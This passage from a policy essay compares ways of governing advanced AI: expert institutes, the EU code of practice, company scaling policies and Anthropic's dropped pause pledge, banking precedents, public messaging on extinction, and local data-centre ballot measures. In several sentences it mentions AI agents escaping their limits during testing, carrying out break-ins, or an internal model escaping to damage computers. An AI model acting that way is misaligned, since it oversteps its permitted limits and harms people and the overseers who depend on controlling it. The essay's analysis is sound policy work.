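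The later changes look more serious. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reports that by November the institute had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had asked the institute's staff to report informally to the White House. The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It did help write ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their limits during training or testing (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

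A body few voters have heard of has few defenders when a new administration wants to change it. But public concern didn't protect the American institute either. It stopped publishing in the same months that worry about AI was growing fastest.

### The EU's code of practice and the standards bodies

The code of practice spells out how developers can meet the AI Act's general duties. The EU's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. They worked through three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

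The safety chapter requires developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model, along with the risks from weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. A developer that signs may continue developing a model only if it judges these risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself. This is probably the best result that quiet drafting has achieved on AGI. It carries fines because legislators had already passed the Act.

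Industry had some influence on the drafting. Campaign groups complained that developers had their own workshops with the experts leading it, while other participants had to compete for attention in much larger meetings.

Technical standards bodies have been slower. The Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk uses of AI by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which was one reason the EU postponed its requirements for those uses. The delay benefited companies that disliked the requirements, whether or not they caused it. In early 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half the members of the committee writing the standards came from companies or consultancies.

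Standards can also be easy to meet. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, a company can be certified for managing its AI risks in an orderly way, but the standard sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable.

### Company frameworks and the dropped pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would need better filters and better protection against theft. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

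Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, which it activated in May 2025. The policy was voluntary and hardly any voters had read it, but it then became a model for laws in California and New York and for the EU code, all of which made such frameworks compulsory.

Anthropic had also described the policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary, but the company dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026.

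Part of Anthropic's explanation was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before the trial ended. Anthropic also thought that it would later need some safeguards that one company couldn't achieve alone, and it saw little federal interest in requiring them of everyone.

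Williams and Freund point out that the pledge was weaker than it looked. A later version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without similar safeguards was about to reach the same capabilities. The pledge also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Still, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

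Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, but it mostly evaluates itself. As far as outsiders can tell, the pledge never delayed a model before Anthropic dropped it. Anthropic has signed the EU code, so it is still supposed to stop if it finds a model's risks unacceptable, and it answers to a regulator on that commitment.

### Leicht's argument against a popular movement

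Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks a mass movement would damage quiet work with experts and regulators. He wrote *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In it, he argued that building a movement would put safety advocates' genuine public support and expert credibility at risk.

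Public support influences politicians because they take it as a sign of a wider mood. If 5,000 people call a senator's office to oppose a bill, the senator worries about the many others who feel the same way but didn't call. If a few wealthy donors turn out to have paid to organise the callers, the calls are much weaker evidence of that mood. Leicht thinks the Senate voted 99–1 against banning state AI laws because senators believed the opposition to the ban was real. He fears that once a movement's funding becomes public, opponents will dismiss even the support it would have had without the money.

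Experts would suffer by association with radical protesters. Research on environmental protest suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only if people see the two as clearly separate. In AI safety, the same funders often support both. Few people know the technical arguments, so the most visible protest may determine what they think the whole field wants. Transformer describes a protest outside Anthropic's office whose coverage included an AI-generated picture of a pink-haired woman screaming in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner.

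Leicht also doubts that a movement could keep up with AI as it develops. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would now have an unworkable demand, and its members might see changing it as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits because they can measure progress by counting deaths, but there is no such count for a fall in the risk of extinction. He expects more popular causes, such as hostility to technology companies, to take over the movement.

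Experts' rules go out of date too. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is the kind of number Leicht thinks a movement would find hard to give up. Campaigners can't easily change a slogan that people have marched behind, but the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

So far the polls don't show the damage he predicted. The book came out, protests continued, and in 2026 most Democrats and most Republicans still wanted more regulation. This is only weak evidence against him, because his argument was about how officials interpret public support, and these polls didn't include officials.

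Leicht still relies on existing public opinion and wants small groups to speak for particular constituencies, so he isn't calling for silence. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, agrees that officials are a good audience but objects to a cautious message. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk, and that think tanks avoid the subject to stay respectable. An expert can therefore speak bluntly about loss of control to a small audience. This could persuade officials to race, but under the usual cautious approach a minister might agree to twenty engineers without understanding why they are needed.

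### Why organised business usually wins quiet disputes

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers the main objection to quiet governance. His book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In all four countries, the managers of large companies got the rules they wanted, often against serious political opposition. Culpepper found that the managers relied more on lobbying capacity and on legislators' deference to their expertise than on campaign donations.

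Suppose a ministry sets up a working group to define a "dangerous" AI model. Three AI companies send ten engineers, and the ministry sends a lawyer and a statistician. The engineers know which definitions would cover their next product, and nobody else in the room can check what they claim. Because no newspaper covers the meeting, a minister who overruled the engineers would annoy the companies and gain no votes. The companies can therefore get a narrow definition without bribing or threatening anyone.

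*Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, recounts one of Culpepper's cases. In 1997 a Dutch committee led by a former chief executive, with no union members, wrote a voluntary corporate governance code. Companies largely ignored its forty recommendations. Scholars call this a failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that the managers kept their defences against takeovers, which was mainly what they had wanted.

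Managers lose this advantage when voters start to care. Journalists learn the technical details, politicians see that they can win votes on the issue, and executives can no longer get their way just by making a complicated argument. This happened with executive pay in several countries.

Several episodes in AI fit the theory. The industry helped defeat SB 1047 while few voters cared much about it, and got a milder law in SB 53. Illinois required safety audits only in 2026, once voters cared more. AI companies and their investors also began spending heavily on elections, which they might not have done if quiet lobbying still worked.

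Culpepper's theory fits the dropped pause pledge less well. Anthropic didn't have to out-lobby anyone, because the promise was its own. Anthropic said the problem was that rivals could keep going while it stopped. The theory helps explain why no law held those rivals to the same promise, but competition explains why Anthropic dropped the pledge.

The changes to the American institute fit even less well, because the available evidence suggests that the White House drove them more than business did. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the institute more money and support. That doesn't look like lobbying to weaken it, though a company might want a friendly government tester to avoid a strict one.

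AI companies also disagree with one another. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) notes that governments can play companies off against each other when they disagree, as Britain did with its banks after the financial crisis. Anthropic backed SB 53, while Leading the Future's donors paid for campaigns against stricter rules, so officials can find at least one company with inside knowledge to support a tougher proposal.

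Officials can also resist business influence if they have their own expertise. In *Policy Design Below the Political Radar*, Simstich (2025) studied German rules that make producers of single-use plastics pay towards dealing with the waste. Few voters were interested, but officials with an institutional interest in the design used their expertise to limit businesses' influence. Simstich chose this single case because it was unusual, but it still supports hiring technical staff, since a working group with ten government engineers might define "dangerous" differently.

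### Whether experts could impose a costly limit

The best-known example of experts quietly imposing a costly rule on an industry comes from banking. Central bankers from ten countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted foreign exchange markets. The committee has no legal authority, so member countries have to write its agreements into their own rules.

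In 1988 the committee agreed that international banks must have capital worth at least 8% of their assets, after weighting the assets by risk. Capital here is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A $100 million loan to a company counted in full, so it required $8 million of capital. The same amount in mortgages counted for half, so it required $4 million. A bank with too little capital had to raise more or lend less. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the rule.

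A comparable AI rule might require developers to prove a certain amount of safety for each increase in capability. But the bankers had advantages that AI experts lack. Supervisors could already inspect banks and punish them under national law. They could also measure capital fairly well, whereas Anthropic couldn't tell whether its own models had crossed a threshold.

The 1988 agreement wasn't entirely quiet, either. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, many members of Congress resented giving the International Monetary Fund money that would help American banks out of bad loans. In return for the money, Congress ordered regulators in a 1983 law to strengthen capital requirements. American banks complained that Japanese rivals with less capital would undercut them, which gave American regulators a reason to seek an international rule. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on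 a joint standard, and other countries had to consider that if they didn't join, their banks might lose access to New York and London.

When attention faded, the Basel Committee's rules became more lenient toward the largest banks. The 2004 version let them use their own models to estimate how risky their assets were, and many entered the 2008 crisis with too little capital. In 2010, with the public furious about bailouts, the same committee of experts raised the requirement for the safest kind of capital from 2% to 7%, including a buffer.

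The AI bodies can be compared by what they could do to a developer that didn't want to cooperate.

| Body or rule | Can it examine a model without consent? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No |
| US institute | No | No |
| Standards bodies | No | Only if a law adopts the standard |
| Company frameworks | No | Only if the company agrees |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Yes | Yes, within the EU |

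The Commission is the exception because a legislature gave it powers. It can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which would be costly for the developer, but it couldn't stop the developer from training its next model in the United States. Experts working quietly have shown that they can test models, inform governments and write usable rules. They have not yet made any developer give up a large amount of money or time, and the Basel case suggests that to do that they would need legal powers and a government that wanted a strict rule.

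### Quiet drafting followed by public pressure

Banking suggests a mixed strategy. Specialists draft and test a strict rule while few people are watching, then wait for public anger to get it passed. This follows Kingdon's advice to have a proposal ready before a policy window opens. It also answers part of Culpepper's objection, because companies lose some of their advantage once the rule goes to a vote.

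One risk of this strategy is that a specialist who needs companies' cooperation for years may write a milder draft than the crisis would allow. And if the same donors pay for the drafting and the protests, Leicht's warning applies to both. The drafters would be safer leaving the campaigning to separately funded groups, or relying on events to raise concern. The break-ins of 2026, which no movement organised, raised concern about AI.

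Quiet work also depends on earlier public alarm more than its supporters tend to admit. Britain created its institute during the alarm of 2023. In October 2026, after the year's AI incidents, the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

After the 2026 elections, nobody can keep AI as a whole out of politics, but most voters will never follow the details of a testing standard. Some federal work has become less public than experts would like. According to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, the White House kept its testing rules private and did not disclose in August when companies would start using them. This secrecy keeps out campaigners, but also independent scientists who could tell officials when a company is wrong.

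Under the White House accord, companies promised minimum standards by the end of January 2027, and these will be a good test of Culpepper's theory. Voters care more about AI than they did a year ago, but the companies still know far more than officials about how their models work. If the standards let each company decide what its auditor may examine, they will look a lot like the Dutch code of 1997.

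## Governing AI through present harms instead of AGI

AI companies' technical knowledge gives them much less of an advantage when the subject is an electricity bill or a chatbot that a teenager talks to every night. Some campaigners therefore want to leave AGI out of it and build support on present harms, which also include lost jobs, fraud and cyberattacks. They hope the resulting rules will reduce the larger risks too. (Futerman's general worries route is much the same idea.)

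Suppose the science minister holds a hearing on children and chatbots. Parents testify, newspapers cover it, and parliament makes companies test chatbots and report serious harm. Nobody at the hearing says that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, so the minister has no new reason to ask for a crash programme to build it. In the earlier accounting, a campaign about present harms like this one adds almost nothing to m or k, so it can lower risk overall even if the new requirements do only a little good.

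Some present harms draw more attention than others to what can be gained from AI. A warning that AI will replace half of all office workers also describes an enormously valuable product, and investors may see it that way. A warning about AI cyberattacks shows security officials that AI is a weapon. Warnings about electricity prices are safer, because few people will decide to build AGI first after reading about rising bills.

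### Why extinction may be the wrong opening

In 2026 a technology founder new to AI safety argued online that the field opens with extinction, the message least likely to make people act. The founder's main evidence was a randomised trial by Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14, the lowest.

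Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people, and extinction did worst in every demographic group. Jobs and children's safety did best, so the two studies differ on how well job losses mobilise people. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction is a weak message because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth (which makes a fast AI takeover feel unrealistic), and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

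*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an awkward exception because it did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many people then still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, which is plausible but is an explanation after the fact. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public concern about AI, so they are not neutral about how to campaign.

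The founder also compared PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that got over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition is much easier than going to a march. The two message tests are better evidence that messages about extinction move fewer people.

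### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics make the stronger claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

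Each participant saw either five headlines with short introductions or no headlines. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

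The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. "Unclear" means the result was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, unclear |
| Immediate harm would matter (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |
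| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |

If the headlines had distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and that result did not replicate in the larger June study. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that individual readers become distracted, at least right after reading a few headlines.

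The experiments provide much less evidence about institutions. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a regulator with ten engineers has to decide what they will test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The main gap for the dispute over AGI awareness is that Hoes and Gilardi report nothing about support for racing. Someone could finish reading the headlines about existential risk more afraid of extinction and also more determined that China shouldn't build AGI first, but the study would measure only the fear. Participants came away believing that AI was more capable of something terrible (the first row of the table), which fits Karnofsky's worry as well as the campaigners' hopes. Researchers could show participants the same headlines in a future study and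 ask whether their country should build the most powerful AI before its rivals, even with less testing.

### Who defeated the moratorium on state laws

The best example of a coalition built on present harms is the one that stopped Congress from freezing state AI laws in 2025. Republican leaders had put a ten-year moratorium into Donald Trump's tax and spending bill. They later changed it so that states regulating AI would lose federal money for broadband or AI infrastructure.

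Opponents had very different worries. A group of parents whose children had died after being harmed online wrote to Congress. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes one of them, Megan Garcia, who was suing a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of their voices. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, talked about robocalls and deepfakes. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Many state officials simply didn't want Washington to take away their powers.

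The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among the opponents of the moratorium. On the right, distrust of technology companies was probably as important as any particular harm. The Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes how the activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies.

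Supporters of the moratorium lost despite arguing that a patchwork of state laws would help China. But their opponents had not rejected the race with China. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press that all conservatives agreed "we need to beat China". Cantwell wanted a federal framework that would speed up American leadership in AI while protecting consumers. Fear of what AI might become was a minor theme, though Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene warned that nobody knew what it would be able to do in ten years.

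The 99–1 vote overstates how secure the victory was. Two days earlier, Senator Ted Cruz had negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and artists' voices. Critics said states could still have lost those laws if the laws put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn backed out on Monday night and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision. Once the moratorium had clearly failed, Cruz voted to remove it too. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, written by supporters of the moratorium, takes this as a sign that many senators dropped the issue only to save the larger bill.

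The vote helped people worried about AGI. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act weeks before, and California was still considering SB 53. The moratorium would have made both states choose between those laws and federal money. People with longer-term concerns also did some of the organising. MacKenzie reports in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that Americans for Responsible Innovation helped bring together more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators. Its president, Brad Carson, later helped found Public First.

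But Cruz's compromise shows how such a coalition could break up. A better-drafted exemption might have satisfied Blackburn. The laws on children and music would then have survived, and supporters of the laws on catastrophic risk would have lost their most popular allies.

### What the data-centre measures restrict

The 41 local measures on data centres in November 2026 were in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin. Other counts reach 47, probably because some trackers count several questions in one town separately. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and that 77% of voters sided against the data centres. It also cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to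 1.

The measures vary a lot, as these examples from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) show:

| Place | Rule | Vote in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbard | No data centres at all | 76% |
| Trenton | None above 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Grove City | A public vote on any very large development | 54.6% |
| Perry | A bond to back promises of jobs and tax revenue before any tax incentives, plus noise limits | 87% |

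A Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some places adopted pauses as short as 180 days. In Harwood, the one place where the industry won, voters declined to require public hearings on large industrial projects.

Voters mostly wanted lower bills, less noise and more say over what developers build near them. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) quotes an Ohio professor who found about the same level of concern over electricity in cities, suburbs and farming areas. Angela Huffman, who helped lead the opposition in Upper Sandusky, doesn't oppose AI in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

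The measures nonetheless restrict something every AI developer needs. A limit on a building's power supply applies whether the computers inside are answering customers or training a secret model. So far, though, the limits don't seem to have slowed developers much. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. The technology founder cites a much larger effect, saying that local opposition stalled over $156 billion of construction in 2025, but that figure probably includes projects that residents held up without a ban. Even so, the biggest companies kept increasing their budgets.

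In Ohio, projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) expects existing sites to become more valuable under the new limits because they will face less competition. A company that has already secured its sites could therefore have an advantage over one that hasn't.

The usual limit of 25 megawatts also leaves room for a lot of AI computing. An Nvidia H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a 25-megawatt site could run almost 18,000 of them, nearly nine times as many chips as DeepSeek reported using for the model behind R1. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. The limits keep out the largest campuses, but a developer can build several small sites, move to another town, or build abroad in places such as Abu Dhabi, where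 a town council's limits don't apply.

### Rules on products and rules on development

Suppose a company trains a model in 2027 to do the company's AI research and never offers it to customers. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a plan for users who talk about suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. The law would not cover the research model, because no member of the public talks to it. Yet that model could be the company's most dangerous system, since it can help build its successors.

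Employment rules have the same limitation. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and has required employers to tell workers when AI influences decisions such as hiring. The law may protect job seekers, but it covers only how employers use AI and doesn't restrict what developers train. As Futerman warned, companies could respond to such rules by keeping their best systems in-house.

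Other responses to visible harms do reach developers:

| Visible harm | Response | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by AI agents | Illinois's yearly safety audits | How a developer manages its strongest models |
| Cyberattacks | Incident reports under SB 53 | Some serious incidents, including inside the company |
| Electricity bills | Trenton's 25-megawatt limit | Any large computing site |
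| A child's death | Lawsuits such as Garcia's | The developer, after the harm |
| Harmful chatbot conversations | SB 243 | Only chatbots that people use |
| Unfair hiring | Illinois's employment law | Only what employers do |

Liability is hard to classify as a response to either present harms or AGI. A company that has paid damages for a death has a reason to test its next model more carefully, and it could also be liable if an internal model escaped and damaged someone else's computers. But the threat of a lawsuit discourages ordinary harms much better than the largest ones, because a company can't pay more than it is worth and nobody could sue after human extinction.

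The founder replies that narrow rules grow. In Britain, the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, who had seen harmful material on Instagram, added to the pressure for the Online Safety Act of 2023. The act went well beyond that kind of content, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. It is a good example of a law expanding after the event that prompted it, but it has expanded from one kind of online service to another and still doesn't regulate what companies train. The founder admits nobody has shown that a narrow trigger will lead to rules on the most advanced AI.

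Under the earlier accounting, whether a campaign on present harms reduces risk can depend on what the resulting law covers. Suppose the campaign raises the chance of an audit law by 30 percentage points, the law removes half a point of risk, and the campaign brings AGI only three days closer. On average, the campaign then removes 0.15 points of risk through the law and adds 0.02 by bringing AGI closer. If the law covers only products and removes a twentieth of a point, the campaign removes 0.015 points, slightly less than it adds. Limits on data centres could reduce risk more than either law, because they might delay AGI. A one-month delay would remove about 0.2 points, as long as companies didn't just build somewhere else.

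Campaigning against present harms might also reduce extinction risk more directly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. The paper describes possible mechanisms but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

### Holding the coalition together

If residents oppose a data centre because of their bills, a developer can win them over by paying for its own power station. The Trump administration got companies to promise to pay their own way, and after the November votes an industry group announced a voluntary pledge to invest in communities and avoid straining local power and water supplies. If these promises work, opposition could shrink while computing capacity keeps growing. Some restrictions would remain even then, because towns wrote them into their charters,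 and voters would have to approve any repeal of the Kansas ban.

The coalition's members also want different things. Groups in Capital B's account see the fight over data centres as part of a long struggle against environmental racism, while the Heritage Foundation wants to beat China. Both could oppose the moratorium because they only had to agree on leaving states alone, but they would find it much harder to agree on what a federal law should require. One reader responding to Transformer's call for a broader movement feared that left-wing causes would absorb AI safety and that a right-wing government would then ignore it.

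A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about water is also being less than honest, because she asks residents to trust her without telling them why she came. If they find out from a newspaper, they may feel used, and the industry can describe their real complaints as a front for something else. She could avoid this by saying that she worries about both. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that mentioning extinction wouldn't make residents care less about present harms, but she might still lose some members. One person who answered the founder's essay thought the arguments about extinction were wrong and refused to join a movement focused solely on it, but would happily join one about the harms already visible.

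People who want to lead with extinction also have an argument about what voters would accept. Another of Transformer's readers objected that unemployment and extinction are different problems, and that it makes no sense to focus on the people AI affects most when extinction would affect everyone equally. The difference matters most for the strictest proposals. Job losses might justify taxing AI companies or paying workers, and high electricity bills might justify making data centres buy their own power. Neither would justify stopping advanced AI for decades and giving up the medicines it might have produced. A legislator who has heard only about electricity bills would be right to choose the milder remedy.

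Like the pause campaigner, the founder wants the public to apply pressure and experts to write the laws. The founder also praises ControlAI for talking directly to British politicians about extinction, which persuaded more than a hundred of them to publicly support AI safety measures. Dividing the roles between the public and experts could work for audits, which voters and experts can support for different reasons. It is much less likely to work for a long halt, because voters would notice what they were giving up and ask why.
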